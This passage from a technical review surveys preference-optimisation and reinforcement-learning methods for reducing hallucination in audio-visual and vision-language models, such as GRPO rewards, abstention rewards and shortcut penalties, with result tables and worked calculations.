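The type of damage mattered more here than it did for Qwen2-Audio. Adding heavy noise in 500 small steps gave the 80.4% accuracy in the table. Replacing the input with pure noise gave 79.9%, random clips gave 79.0%, and blank inputs gave 77.0%. Adding only 10 steps of noise gave 72.7%, hardly better than without training, because the damaged inputs were too similar to the originals.

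Training on clips with swapped soundtracks also helped. Training only on clips with their original soundtracks gave 76.7%, only on swapped ones 78.2%, and on both 80.4%. Adding questions that require both picture and sound made no difference.

A more direct test supports the intended mechanism for questions about the picture. Before training, damaging the picture lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.50, and damaging the irrelevant sound lowered it by 1.09. After training with MoD-DPO++, the drops were 2.48 and 0.25. Chaubey and colleagues don't report this measurement for questions about sound, where the model makes more mistakes.

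The training did not reduce general ability. Qwen2.5-Omni's score on DailyOmni, a test of joint audio-visual understanding, rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, and its scores on general video and audio tests rose by one to two points. Its score on speech questions stayed at about 59%, so there is no sign that the benefit extends to spoken words.

### Training on shifted soundtracks

The methods so far mainly teach a model which sounds are present. Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni to notice when sounds occur. They took videos of accidents and moved the sound earlier or later, as in their THUD benchmark.

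The training answers must give accurate times, so Gemini proposed times for each visible event and its sound. GPT and Claude then checked the visible event's time from the frames, and people checked the sound's time. For one shifted clip, the chosen answer puts the fall at 5.0 seconds and the impact sound at about 3.1 seconds, while the rejected answer describes the two as synchronised.

Some pairs use the same two answers for both versions of a video. The answer describing synchronised sound is chosen for the original and rejected for the shifted version. Neither the wording nor the picture reveals which answer is better, so a model has to compare the picture with the sound. This removes the shortcut that let image models learn from preference pairs without images.

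Supervised training first taught the model to report the times. DPO then trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, including pairs about ordinary videos to protect its general ability. The table gives accuracy on Wen and colleagues' own synchronization test, VGGSoundSync (an outside test), and Video-MME (a general video benchmark).

| Training | Own synchronization test | VGGSoundSync | Video-MME |
|---|---|---|---|
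| None | 34.3% | 36.8% | 69.2% |
| Supervised, synchronization data only | 73.9% | – | – |
| Supervised, mixed with general video | 76.1% | 46.7% | 43.8% |
| Supervised, then DPO | 83.1% | 56.4% | 70.1% |

A model can get the starting score of 34.3% by labelling nearly every clip as synchronised, since a third of the clips are unaltered. Supervised training on the synchronisation data added about 40 of the 49 points gained, and DPO added the remaining nine.

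The improvement on VGGSoundSync shows that the training also helped on other videos, though the model still got more than four in ten wrong. Before training, it missed even large shifts between sound and image. Afterward, it missed small shifts more often than large ones, as one would expect from a model that compares the timing of the two.

The pairs with reversed answers were not essential to this result. Wen and colleagues also tested a simpler version that used the supervised model's own mistakes as rejected answers and left out reversed answers and general video data. It reached 55.7% on VGGSoundSync, less than a point below the full recipe.

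They also conclude that DPO protects general ability, because training on the supervised mixture reduced the Video-MME score to 43.8%, while the DPO version scored 70.1%. But the DPO version started from a different model, one trained only on synchronization data, for which they report no Video-MME score. Their results therefore don't show whether DPO restored lost ability or started from a model that hadn't lost any.

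Wen and colleagues found that training on timing brought only marginal gains on THUD's muted and swapped soundtracks until they added examples of each. In these examples, the correct answer for a muted clip states that the soundtrack is silent. When the soundtrack has been swapped, such as a voice explaining how to use a centrifuge during an optics demonstration, the correct answer points out the mismatch.

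After a small amount of supervised training on such examples, the model ranked first among those tested on swapped clips and second on muted ones. Its average score across the three kinds of alteration was 28 percentage points higher than before any training. But Wen and colleagues had not yet run a complete study of preference training on muted and swapped sound, so most of their evidence for DPO concerns timing. A developer who wants a model to recognise silence should include silent clips in the training data and test on them separately.

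## Reinforcement learning with rewards for grounded answers

With preference pairs, a model learns from answers that exist before a round of training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, and a program or a judge model scores each one. Developers no longer have to supply a bad answer for every mistake, but they need a score that distinguishes an answer based on the evidence from a lucky guess, because giving one point for a correct final answer rewards both equally.

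### How GRPO works

Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO in 2024 for mathematical reasoning in text models, and many multimodal methods build on it. Each GRPO update has four steps.

1. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question.

2. A reward function gives each answer a number, rᵢ.

3. A formula converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the answer is than the rest of its group:

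   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

4. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the question about the street clip is "Is the dog making a sound?" and the model writes four answers. The correct answer is "no".

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
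|---|---|---|
| No, the only sound is a siren. | 1 | +1 |
| Yes, it is barking. | 0 | −1 |
| Yes, it is panting. | 0 | −1 |
| No, its mouth is closed. | 1 | +1 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so a correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1. *MIRL* (2026) divides by G when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 would give advantages of about ±0.87.

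The first and last answers get the same advantage, although the last one relies on the picture. Training therefore reinforces judging sounds from the picture as much as judging them from the audio.

The advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. If three of the four were correct, each correct answer would get +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If all four were correct, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

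For step 4, Xiao, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Escape the Language Prior*, give the loss for one token as

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good answer gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. GRPO averages this loss over the tokens of each answer and over the group, and usually adds a KL penalty like the one in DPO's objective.

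### Rewarding the rejection of a false premise

The photograph of a surfing dog with the question about a ball's colour comes from Zhang and colleagues, who also tested three ways to make models reject such questions. They took images from an existing collection and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite ordinary questions to conflict with the pictures. After human checks, they had 18,000 examples for training and 2,000 for testing.

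The first method was to prompt the model to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned. The second was supervised training on 10,000 examples. The third was reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples, with a reward of +1 if the answer matched the reference answer in meaning and −1 if it didn't. Zhang and colleagues used REINFORCE++, a different algorithm from GRPO, and used Llama-3.3-70B to check whether the two answers matched.

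The table uses grades from GPT-4o because Llama also supplied the reward. It shows the percentage of answers in which the model accepted something false about the image.

| Model | Before | Prompt | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
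| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

Reinforcement learning had the lowest hallucination rate for every model, whether Llama or GPT-4o graded the answers, so the models had not simply learned to score well with one grader. But results varied more between runs than with supervised training. InstructBLIP began to produce long, repetitive and irrelevant text during training, and it lost about three quarters of its score on two general tests.

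Every test question has a false premise, so a model that rejected every premise would have a hallucination rate of zero. The general benchmarks partly check for this, because their questions are ordinary. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores on most of them hardly changed, so that model probably does not reject every premise. A direct test would be to ask about a ball that is in the picture and count how often the model denies that it is there.

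### Descriptions that can replace the picture

A model may answer a question about an image correctly by relying on its language prior instead of the image. To discourage this, Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Ground What You See*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to plan where to look, write a caption, reason and then answer. A separate language model receives only the caption and the question, and if it answers correctly, the first model gets an additional reward.

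Pan and colleagues don't name their training data. They compare the method with supervised training and plain GRPO on two hallucination tests, VideoHallucer (for video) and POPE, and on several tests of general ability. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MMVU (expert questions about video) | MathVista (mathematics) | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 57.6 | 63.7 | 86.3 |
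| Supervised | 43.5 | 82.2 | 62.7 | 54.7 | 83.9 |
| Plain GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 62.1 | 69.3 | 86.8 |
| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 | 65.6 | 69.4 | 88.6 |

Plain GRPO raised all three general scores but lowered both hallucination scores. The full method raised all five.

The caption reward accounts for only part of this improvement. Without it, the score was 48.6 on VideoHallucer and 86.6 on POPE, about two points lower on each. The method also generates 64 answers to each training question and keeps the half of the questions with the most varied rewards, to avoid groups of answers from which the model learns nothing. Training on all the questions instead lowered the VideoHallucer score by 1.4 points. An additional loss term, meant to stop training on one example from disturbing answers to unrelated ones, added 2.5 points.

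*Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea without a second model. The model being trained writes the description, then answers the question again from the description alone. The method calculates separate advantages for the two rounds, so a good description can earn credit even if the first answer was wrong. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 steps took about 13 hours, compared with 10.5 hours for standard GRPO.

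Their 47,000 training examples cover mathematics, science and general questions about images. As a baseline, they trained the same models on the same examples but rewarded only the final answer. The table lists HallusionBench separately from the average of the six other tests, which is calculated here from the published scores.

| Model | HallusionBench: before | Answer reward | Vision-SR1 | Other tests: before | Answer reward | Vision-SR1 |
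|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 27.1 | 67.4 | 68.3 | 37.0 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.7 | 66.6 | 68.9 | 39.8 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 71.9 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 39.9 | 41.3 | 45.2 |

Most of the improvement on HallusionBench came from the answer reward, and the description reward added one to two points. The 3-billion-parameter model's gain is hard to interpret because it started at 27.1 on questions with yes-or-no answers. If that score is plain accuracy, the model did far worse than guessing before training, and much of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format.

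Li and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the right answer after a description that didn't support it. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash try to answer from each description and counted how often Gemini failed when the model had been right. The published averages don't match the individual results. In averages recalculated from those results, the rate fell from 9.1% to 8.4% for the smaller Qwen model and stayed at 8.7% for the larger one. The description reward therefore had little effect on the shortcut it was meant to remove.

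The shared language prior may explain this. If a description mentions an apple without its colour, the same model can guess "red" in the second round and earn the reward. The separate reader in Pan and colleagues' method can make the same guess. Neither reward checks details outside the question, so a description that correctly calls the car blue can earn the full reward even if it also mentions a bicycle that isn't in the image. Checking each claim against the image would detect the bicycle but take more computation.

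### Reasoning from the sound alone

For questions about sound, a model without access to the picture can provide a reference that the picture can't distort. *When Eyes and Ears Disagree* uses this idea in RL-CoMM, a training method for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni. An audio-language model explains what in the soundtrack is relevant to the question. Qwen2.5-Omni then writes one passage about the sound, one about the picture and a final answer.

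The model is trained with three rewards. The first is for following this format. The second requires both a correct answer and a passage about the sound that is close in meaning to the reference, as measured by a small text-comparison model. The third is for correct answers and for agreement between the passages about the sound and the picture. A second stage then trains the model on the labelled answers and makes it more confident in them.

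Training began with a warm-up on 100 examples, then used data from MUSIC-AVQA and AVQA. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the muted-instrument test, one of several visible instruments is silent, and the question is whether that instrument can be heard.

| Training | AVHBench: picture | AVHBench: sound | AVHBench: matching | Muted instrument | MUSIC-AVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
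| None | 65.9 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 8.2 | 55.0 |
| Supervised | – | – | – | 5.5 | 70.4 |
| GRPO | 73.0 | 62.8 | 49.7 | 15.1 | 70.1 |
| RL-CoMM | 79.0 | 65.6 | 51.9 | 27.4 | 79.5 |

On MUSIC-AVQA, which measures general accuracy, the gain was 24.5 points. Supervised training produced most of that gain but made the model slightly worse on muted instruments, so accuracy on ordinary music videos is a poor indicator of whether a model will detect a missing sound.

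On AVHBench, RL-CoMM beat GRPO by 6.0 points on questions about the picture but by only 2.8 points on questions about sound, even though the reference describes the sound. The published precision and F1 scores are inconsistent with the accuracies, so we can't use them to work out how much the false-yes rate fell.

The muted-instrument test has just 73 questions, and the correct answer is always "no". RL-CoMM got 20 right, compared with 11 for GRPO and six before training. RL-CoMM still reported the silent instrument in nearly three quarters of cases, even though the prompt included a note that some of the sound was missing.

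The design of the rewards may limit the gains. The audio-language model is given the correct answer when it writes its reference, so it can produce a plausible explanation for a sound it didn't detect. The reward for agreement is a bigger problem when picture and sound conflict. For the street clip, "a dog barks" agrees better with "a woman walks a dog" than "a siren sounds" does. A wrong answer can also receive this part of the reward, so a response that invents the bark may get some credit.

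Checking the reasoning against the recording could avoid this. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) uses the raw waveform to generate criteria for each question, and revises them during training to target the model's current weaknesses. It reports improvements in both audio perception and reasoning. The criteria can be no more reliable than the system that extracts them.

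### Comparing both inputs with each one alone

*OmniVideo-R1* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) rewards Qwen3-Omni for combining picture and sound. The model answers each question under three conditions: with both inputs, with the silent video, and with the sound alone. It gets an extra 0.3 if its score with both inputs is at least as high as each of the other two scores. The paper calls this an "attention" reward, but it compares the quality of answers and doesn't measure attention weights.

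This reward comes in the second of two training stages. In the first, the model selects segments of the video that are relevant to the question and describes each one, and a judge model checks the descriptions. The first stage used 88,173 examples, and the second used 12,887 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated as strongly dependent on both picture and sound. Both stages use GSPO, a variant of GRPO that calculates the ratio ρ for a whole answer instead of for each token.

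The table gives accuracy on three general audio-visual benchmarks.

| Training | Daily-Omni | WorldSense | OmniVideoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 54.0 | 37.0 |
| GRPO with answer and format rewards | 73.9 | 58.0 | 41.5 |
| OmniVideo-R1 without the attention reward | 82.1 | 65.5 | 43.7 |
| OmniVideo-R1 | 82.8 | 65.8 | 44.8 |

The attention reward added about one point or less on each benchmark. One reason to expect a small effect is that a model gets the full 0.3 bonus even if its score with both inputs only ties its best score with a single input. A model that ignores the soundtrack scores the same with both inputs as with the silent video, so it gets the bonus as long as it doesn't score higher with the sound alone. Requiring a strictly higher score with both inputs, on questions that need both, would deny such a model the bonus.

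The trained model does use sound, since its accuracy on Daily-Omni fell from 82.8% to 68.7% without it. But these benchmarks mostly measure whether the model can find the right answer, and Chen and colleagues' main comparisons don't include a hallucination test. The judge that compares descriptions with video segments is Qwen3-VL, which has no audio encoder, so it can reject a described object that isn't in the segment, such as a car, but can't check described sounds, such as a bark.

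### More weight for words that depend on sound

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In "I hear a siren", the first three words follow easily from the question, and only the last requires listening. Xiao and colleagues developed modality-aware policy optimization (MAPO) to concentrate training on such words. For each token, they compare the model's uncertainty with and without the recording:

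Δh = H(without audio) − H(with audio).

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token, which is high if many tokens are plausible and low if one is nearly certain. A frozen copy of the model provides the value without audio. The weight of token t in an answer of T tokens is

wₜ = T × exp(|Δhₜ| / τ) / Σ exp(|Δh| / τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens in the answer and τ controls how unequal the weights are. A cap limits very large weights. Suppose |Δh| is 1 for "siren" and 0 for the other three words, and τ is 1. Then "siren" gets a weight of 1.90 and each of the others 0.70.

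The formula misses cases where the recording changes the model's answer but not its confidence. Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 90% without the recording and "siren" 90% with it, and the remaining 10% is spread in the same way both times. The entropy is the same in both cases, so Δh is zero and "siren" gets a low weight. A measure of how far the probabilities moved, such as KL divergence, would detect the change.

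A second part of MAPO may partly compensate. It penalises low attention to the audio tokens at content words where |Δh| is small, with a stronger penalty later in the answer and after wrong answers. Xiao and colleagues added it because, as the model reasoned, it attended less to the recording and relied more on its own earlier text. That text only partly replaced the recording. Removing the recording after the first quarter of an answer lowered the untrained model's accuracy on 200 questions that depend on sound by 17 points, and removing it after half of the answer lowered accuracy by six points.

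Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking was trained on AVQA and then on 29,000 questions about general sounds, speech, music and acoustic scenes. Its average accuracy on four audio benchmarks was 73.3% with MAPO and 71.0% with GRPO. In smaller experiments that updated only a small set of added parameters, the token weights raised the average from 69.5% to 70.5%, and adding the attention penalty raised it to 71.4%.

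These gains are in general accuracy, but Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the answers depended on the recording. The table shows accuracy on 200 MMAU questions that the base model answered incorrectly without audio.

| Training | Original recording | Silence | Another recording | No audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| MAPO | 67.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 12.0 |

MAPO was more accurate with the right recording and less accurate without it, as expected if the model relied more on sound and less on guesses. The differences were in the same direction on randomly chosen MMAU questions and on a second benchmark. These results are stronger evidence of reliance on sound than higher attention is, since a model can attend to tokens that don't affect its answer. They don't show how often the model invents sounds in open descriptions. The tests also had no video, so they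 don't show what happens when a picture suggests the wrong sound.

### Rewards for admitting uncertainty

With silence in place of the recording, the best answer to many of these questions would be "I can't tell". An ordinary accuracy reward gives this zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. A three-way reward changes the incentive by giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is

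p − c(1 − p).

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses c and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer only when its probability of being right, p, is greater than c / (1 + c). This threshold is 50% for c = 1, the case that *TIAR* (2026) derives for text models, and 75% for c = 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right about a bark should therefore answer if c is 1 and abstain if c is 3. The threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A visible dog can make the model wrongly confident that it heard a bark, so it answers when it should abstain.

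GRPO complicates this calculation because it rescales the rewards within each group. If a hard question gets three wrong answers and one abstention, a penalty of c = 1 gives rewards of −1, −1, −1 and 0, and the abstention gets an advantage of +1.73. That advantage is the same with c = 0.1 or c = 10. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that also contain a correct answer.

*KARL* (2026), a study of text models, found that groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions had the most influence on how its models learned to abstain. It also reports an "abstention collapse" under fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1. If a model abstains in every answer of a group, all rewards are equal, so GRPO has no signal to move it back towards answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this loss of signal mathematically and argues against treating abstention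 as one more possible answer. It proposes an alternative related to training that rewards both correct answers and accurate statements of confidence.

*TIAR* instead bases the reward for abstaining on the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 when all of the model's attempts fail and 0 when half succeed. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the abstention reward directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination in text models. A developer therefore has to decide how many correct answers to give up for each avoided error.

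A reward for abstaining can also depend on the reason the model gives. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter text model to say what information was missing, and rewarded it if this matched the actual gap. For the street clip without its soundtrack, an equivalent reward would require the model to say that it has no sound, since it could answer "I can't tell" out of habit without recognizing what is missing.

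Experiments with images suggest that this distinction matters. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) asked three image-language models questions that couldn't be answered from the image. With no extra instruction, InternVL3-8B declined 26.6% of them. Telling it to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised this rate by 38.9 percentage points, while a vague instruction to refuse questions that "should not be answered" raised it by 30.9 points. A model can evidently decline many questions without being told to check the evidence.

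Suresh and colleagues also tested supervised training and preference methods such as DPO. These increased refusals more than instructions did, but some responses combined a refusal with an attempted answer. A reward function that only searches for "I can't tell" would give a high score to such a response even if it went on to describe a bark.

These experiments didn't use reinforcement learning. *To Answer or Not to Answer?* (Jian and colleagues, 2026), cited in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), addresses its use in image-language models. *AQUA-Bench* (2026) tests audio-language models on three kinds of unanswerable question, including those whose correct answer is missing from the options. The models often chose an option anyway, but explicit prompts and reasoning recovered much of their ability to decline. This suggests that reward-based training could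 draw on an ability the models already have.

Training a model to abstain also requires questions that it should answer. A developer could ask "Is a dog barking?" about the same clip with a bark on the soundtrack, with only a siren, and with no soundtrack. The correct answers are "yes", "no" and "I can't tell", so a model that always guessed or always refused wouldn't earn the full reward, and it couldn't work out the right answer from the picture alone.

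## Detecting rewards that leave hallucination in place or increase it

Most reinforcement learning for multimodal models rewards the model for a correct final answer, sometimes with a small bonus for proper formatting. Such a reward can raise accuracy without making the model rely on the right input.

1. The reward depends only on the answer. A model that answers "cello" because it hears one gets the same point as a model that sees one or guesses from the question.

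2. In most training clips, picture and sound support the same answer, and the wording of a question often narrows the options. Answers from the wrong input are therefore often correct.

3. GRPO makes every token of a correct answer more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning before it. It also makes an accurate description less likely if a mistake in arithmetic follows. *MIRL* points out that an answer reward can't distinguish errors of perception from errors of reasoning.

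4. Training therefore strengthens whichever way of answering already earns the most reward, and this need not involve the designated modality.

Suppose a model answers questions about instruments from the picture 60% of the time and from the sound 40% of the time. It is right 90% of the time when it uses the picture and 70% when it uses the sound, so its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Answers from the sound average a reward of only 0.70, so their advantage tends to be negative and the model learns to use the sound less. If the sound were more reliable than the picture, the model would learn to use it more, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always weaken grounding.

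### Training without useful images

If the argument is right, a model should improve even when its training images are useless. Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), using Qwen2.5-VL and Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. They ran GRPO with the true diagrams, with blank images, with random images from the same set, and with the true diagrams but most of the text removed. The table gives average accuracy on four visual mathematics benchmarks, all with their normal images.

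| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 50.9 |
| GRPO, true images | 44.7 | 53.5 |
| GRPO, blank images | 42.3 | 53.2 |
| GRPO, random images | 42.5 | 54.2 |
| GRPO, text removed | 42.3 | 53.5 |

A model can still earn rewards on blank images because some of its guesses are correct. Before training, the 7B model solved 9.7% of the Geometry3K problems without the diagram. If one of five sampled answers is right, its advantage is (1 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +2, so GRPO strongly reinforces the reasoning that led to it, even if the model invented the diagram's contents.

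The 0.7-point lead of random images over true ones could easily be chance, and the 3B model did better with true images. The trained models still needed images at test. When Zhang and colleagues blanked the test images, the 7B model lost 22.8 points after normal training and 21.6 after blank-image training. The 3B models lost 18.6 and 16.8. A model can evidently learn to reason better without images and then use that skill on images. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether the models hallucinated more.

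Normal training produced larger gains on questions that contained more text. On MathVerse, one of the four benchmarks, the 7B model gained 5.0 points on questions that state most of the problem in words, but only 0.8 on a group that relies heavily on the diagram.

Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, ran a similar experiment with three runs per condition. The 3B model started at 17.5% on Geometry3K and gained 23.8 points when trained with the true images, 13.7 with no images and 12.5 with grey images. Training without visual information produced more than half of the gain. For the 7B model, training with grey images produced 78% of the gain, with a confidence interval of 64–92%. Some of the gain without visual information could come from learning to write answers that the grading program recognises. But on questions for which the 3B model already wrote such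 answers before training, training without visual information still produced about half of its gain.

*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) also reports that a text-only configuration averaged 56.3%, compared with 55.8% with images.

### Higher scores, weaker grounding

Ye and colleagues also checked which skills had improved. They asked the same question about two images that differ in one detail, and counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. Reading the value at a marked location improved by 14.3 points with true images and 13.8 with grey ones. Finding a point by its name hardly changed with true images and got slightly worse with grey ones.

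With longer training, the changes in the benchmark score and in this second skill diverged further. In two runs of 400 steps with true images and a trainable vision encoder, Geometry3K accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44–45%, while accuracy at finding named points fell from 45.5% to about 41%. A developer who monitored only the benchmark would have missed this decline. The decline isn't inevitable, though, because the 7B model's accuracy at finding named points rose by 3.5 percentage points after ordinary training with true images.

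The same reward worked much better with questions that could be answered only from the picture. One question asked for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot, and a second version of the plot moved that point sideways. The 7B model's accuracy on crowded plots rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training with grey images produced almost no gain. Ye and colleagues then added captions that revealed the answers. The model still earned nearly the full accuracy reward, but after 30 steps its accuracy on plots without captions had risen only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 points when it trained without captions. Because the captions were the only change, this supports the claim that training strengthens whichever way of answering earns the reward. However, coordinate plots are far simpler than street scenes, and the experiment didn't measure how often the model invented objects.

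Ordinary reward training can also help with vision-heavy tasks. *BabyVision* (2026) reports that it raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's score by 4.8 points on a benchmark of basic visual skills. Only a comparison with training on blank images could show how much of that gain came from the pictures.

### Training without sound

Rouditchenko, Bhati and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-R1*, found a similar effect in audio. They trained Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers, with one point each. They trained some versions on AVQA questions with the recordings, some on the same questions without the recordings, and some on ARC-Easy, a set of written science questions.

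The table gives accuracy on MMAU, whose questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The last column, calculated from these scores, is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that remains without the recording. For the untrained Qwen2-Audio, it is (30.5 − 25) / (52.7 − 25), or 20%.

| Model | Training | With recording | Without recording | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
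| Qwen2-Audio | None | 52.7 | 30.5 | 20% |
| | AVQA with recordings | 63.2 | 44.6 | 51% |
| | AVQA without recordings | 58.8 | 42.4 | 51% |
| | Science questions | 60.2 | 42.2 | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | None | 65.9 | 49.3 | 59% |
| | AVQA with recordings | 68.6 | 51.7 | 61% |
| | AVQA without recordings | 65.6 | 49.2 | 60% |
| | Science questions | 68.2 | 51.7 | 62% |

Training on science questions gave Qwen2.5-Omni almost the same accuracy on sound as training on recordings. For Qwen2-Audio, training with recordings raised accuracy by 10.5 points when the model had the recording and by 14.1 when it didn't, so the benefit of having the recording fell from 22.2 to 18.6 points. Before training, Qwen2-Audio's accuracy without audio was close to chance, so part of its gain may come from learning to choose one of the options.

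Training with recordings still gave the best results in this comparison. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the benefit of having the recording during testing stayed at about 17 points, so training hardly changed the model's reliance on sound.

Training can also reward hallucinations directly. Rouditchenko and colleagues had ChatGPT write new questions from captions that Qwen2-Audio had produced. They noticed that some captions mentioned music that wasn't in the recording, so the answer marked correct could be a sound that wasn't there. Training on these questions nevertheless raised Qwen2.5-Omni's MMAU score to 69.9%, above the 68.6% for human-written questions about the same recordings. MMAU doesn't test open descriptions, so the score can't show whether the model also learned to invent more music.

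### Longer reasoning and fading attention

Models trained with answer rewards often write out their reasoning before they answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, compared eight such models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse across five tests of perception and hallucination. They also attended less to image tokens and more to the instruction, especially in deeper layers. Making a model reason for longer reduced its attention to the image further.

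As the reasoning grew longer, accuracy typically rose and then fell. The best length was shorter for perception questions than for mathematics questions. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy.

The kind of training also seemed to matter. On a 500-question perception test, the 7B models trained only with reinforcement learning scored 60–63%. Two models that first had supervised training on reasoning examples scored 56% and 59%. The answer reward is therefore probably not the only cause, and supervised reasoning examples may do more harm. But the models also differed in their training data, and Liu and colleagues did not retrain them under controlled conditions.

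*Seeing Through the Chain* (2026) also found that reasoning models attend less to images than their base models do, and that answers rarely contain hallucinations if the reasoning has none. *Qwen Look Again* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that longer descriptions of 500 images contained more invented objects and mentioned fewer real ones. Prompting the model to write that it was looking at the image again neither reduced the hallucinations nor restored its attention to the image. A model could therefore easily earn a reward for such phrases without looking at the image again.

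Chu and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. With L_c image tokens, L_x prompt tokens and L_y generated tokens, the image's share of the sequence is

L_c / (L_c + L_x + L_y).

With 1,000 image tokens and 100 prompt tokens, the image tokens' share falls from 91% to 48% after 1,000 generated tokens. But the derivation assumes that every token contributes about equally, so it doesn't explain why a model couldn't give the image tokens more weight.

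Fading attention isn't specific to reasoning models. Earlier studies had already observed it in vision-language models during long generation, according to the review in *ReGround* (2026). Ma, Suo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models*, therefore looked for a cause in the reasoning itself. They divided the reasoning of R1-Onevision-7B into ordinary and associative steps, with GPT-5 proposing the labels and three people checking them. Associative steps had about five times the hallucination rate of ordinary steps. This is partly expected, since associative steps go beyond the evidence by definition. *HopChain* (2026) found varied failures in long reasoning, with perception errors the largest group.

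Low attention to the image late in an answer may also be harmless. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) used causal interventions and found that the image has most of its influence early in the answer, after which the model relies more on its own text. The model may not need the image again if its early description is accurate, but later reasoning will probably build on any object it invented. When the model attends to the image still matters, because *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found weaker reasoning in models whose attention to the image peaked mainly during the final answer.

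Reinforcement learning can also make a model pay more attention to what it sees. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, studied agents that act over many turns in four environments. During training, the agents' attention to visual tokens increased, and they answered questions about their surroundings more accurately. An agent that ignores what it sees will often fail its task, which may explain why the result differs from that of training on mathematics problems.

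### A shortcut that appears within a few steps

Most of these studies compare models before and after training. Xu (2026), in *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, tracked throughout training how much a video model relied on the order of events. Xu trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and repeatedly tested it on 640 questions about when events happen, using both the original video and a copy with its frames shuffled. The *visual-hacking score* is the share of answers that were the same for both versions.

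When the model was trained with only an answer reward, the score stayed at about 0.75–0.78 until step 16, then rose to about 0.91 within roughly a dozen steps. A second run gave almost the same result. While the score was at this higher level, the model answered 82% of the questions correctly, so accuracy did not indicate a problem. However, the score can't distinguish a shortcut from a correct answer that doesn't depend on frame order, because it was already high before the rise and some questions may be answerable from single frames.

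Xu then subtracted a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer was correct and stayed the same after shuffling.

| Penalty λ | Answers unchanged | Correct answers | Correct and unchanged | Correct only with the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91% | 82% | 78% | 4% |
| 1 | 67% | 61% | 47% | 14% |
| 2 | 48% | 55% | 38% | 17% |

The last column is the difference between the two before it. The penalty increased the number of correct answers that depended on the order of frames, but it removed many more correct answers than it added. Xu suggests that most of the lost accuracy had come from the shortcut. The reward design could also explain the loss. A well-formatted answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. With λ = 1, a correct answer that stays the same when the frames are shuffled earns 0, less than a wrong answer. The model can therefore avoid the penalty by making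 mistakes. A smaller penalty would keep the reward for correct answers above the reward for wrong ones, but it might suppress the shortcut less.

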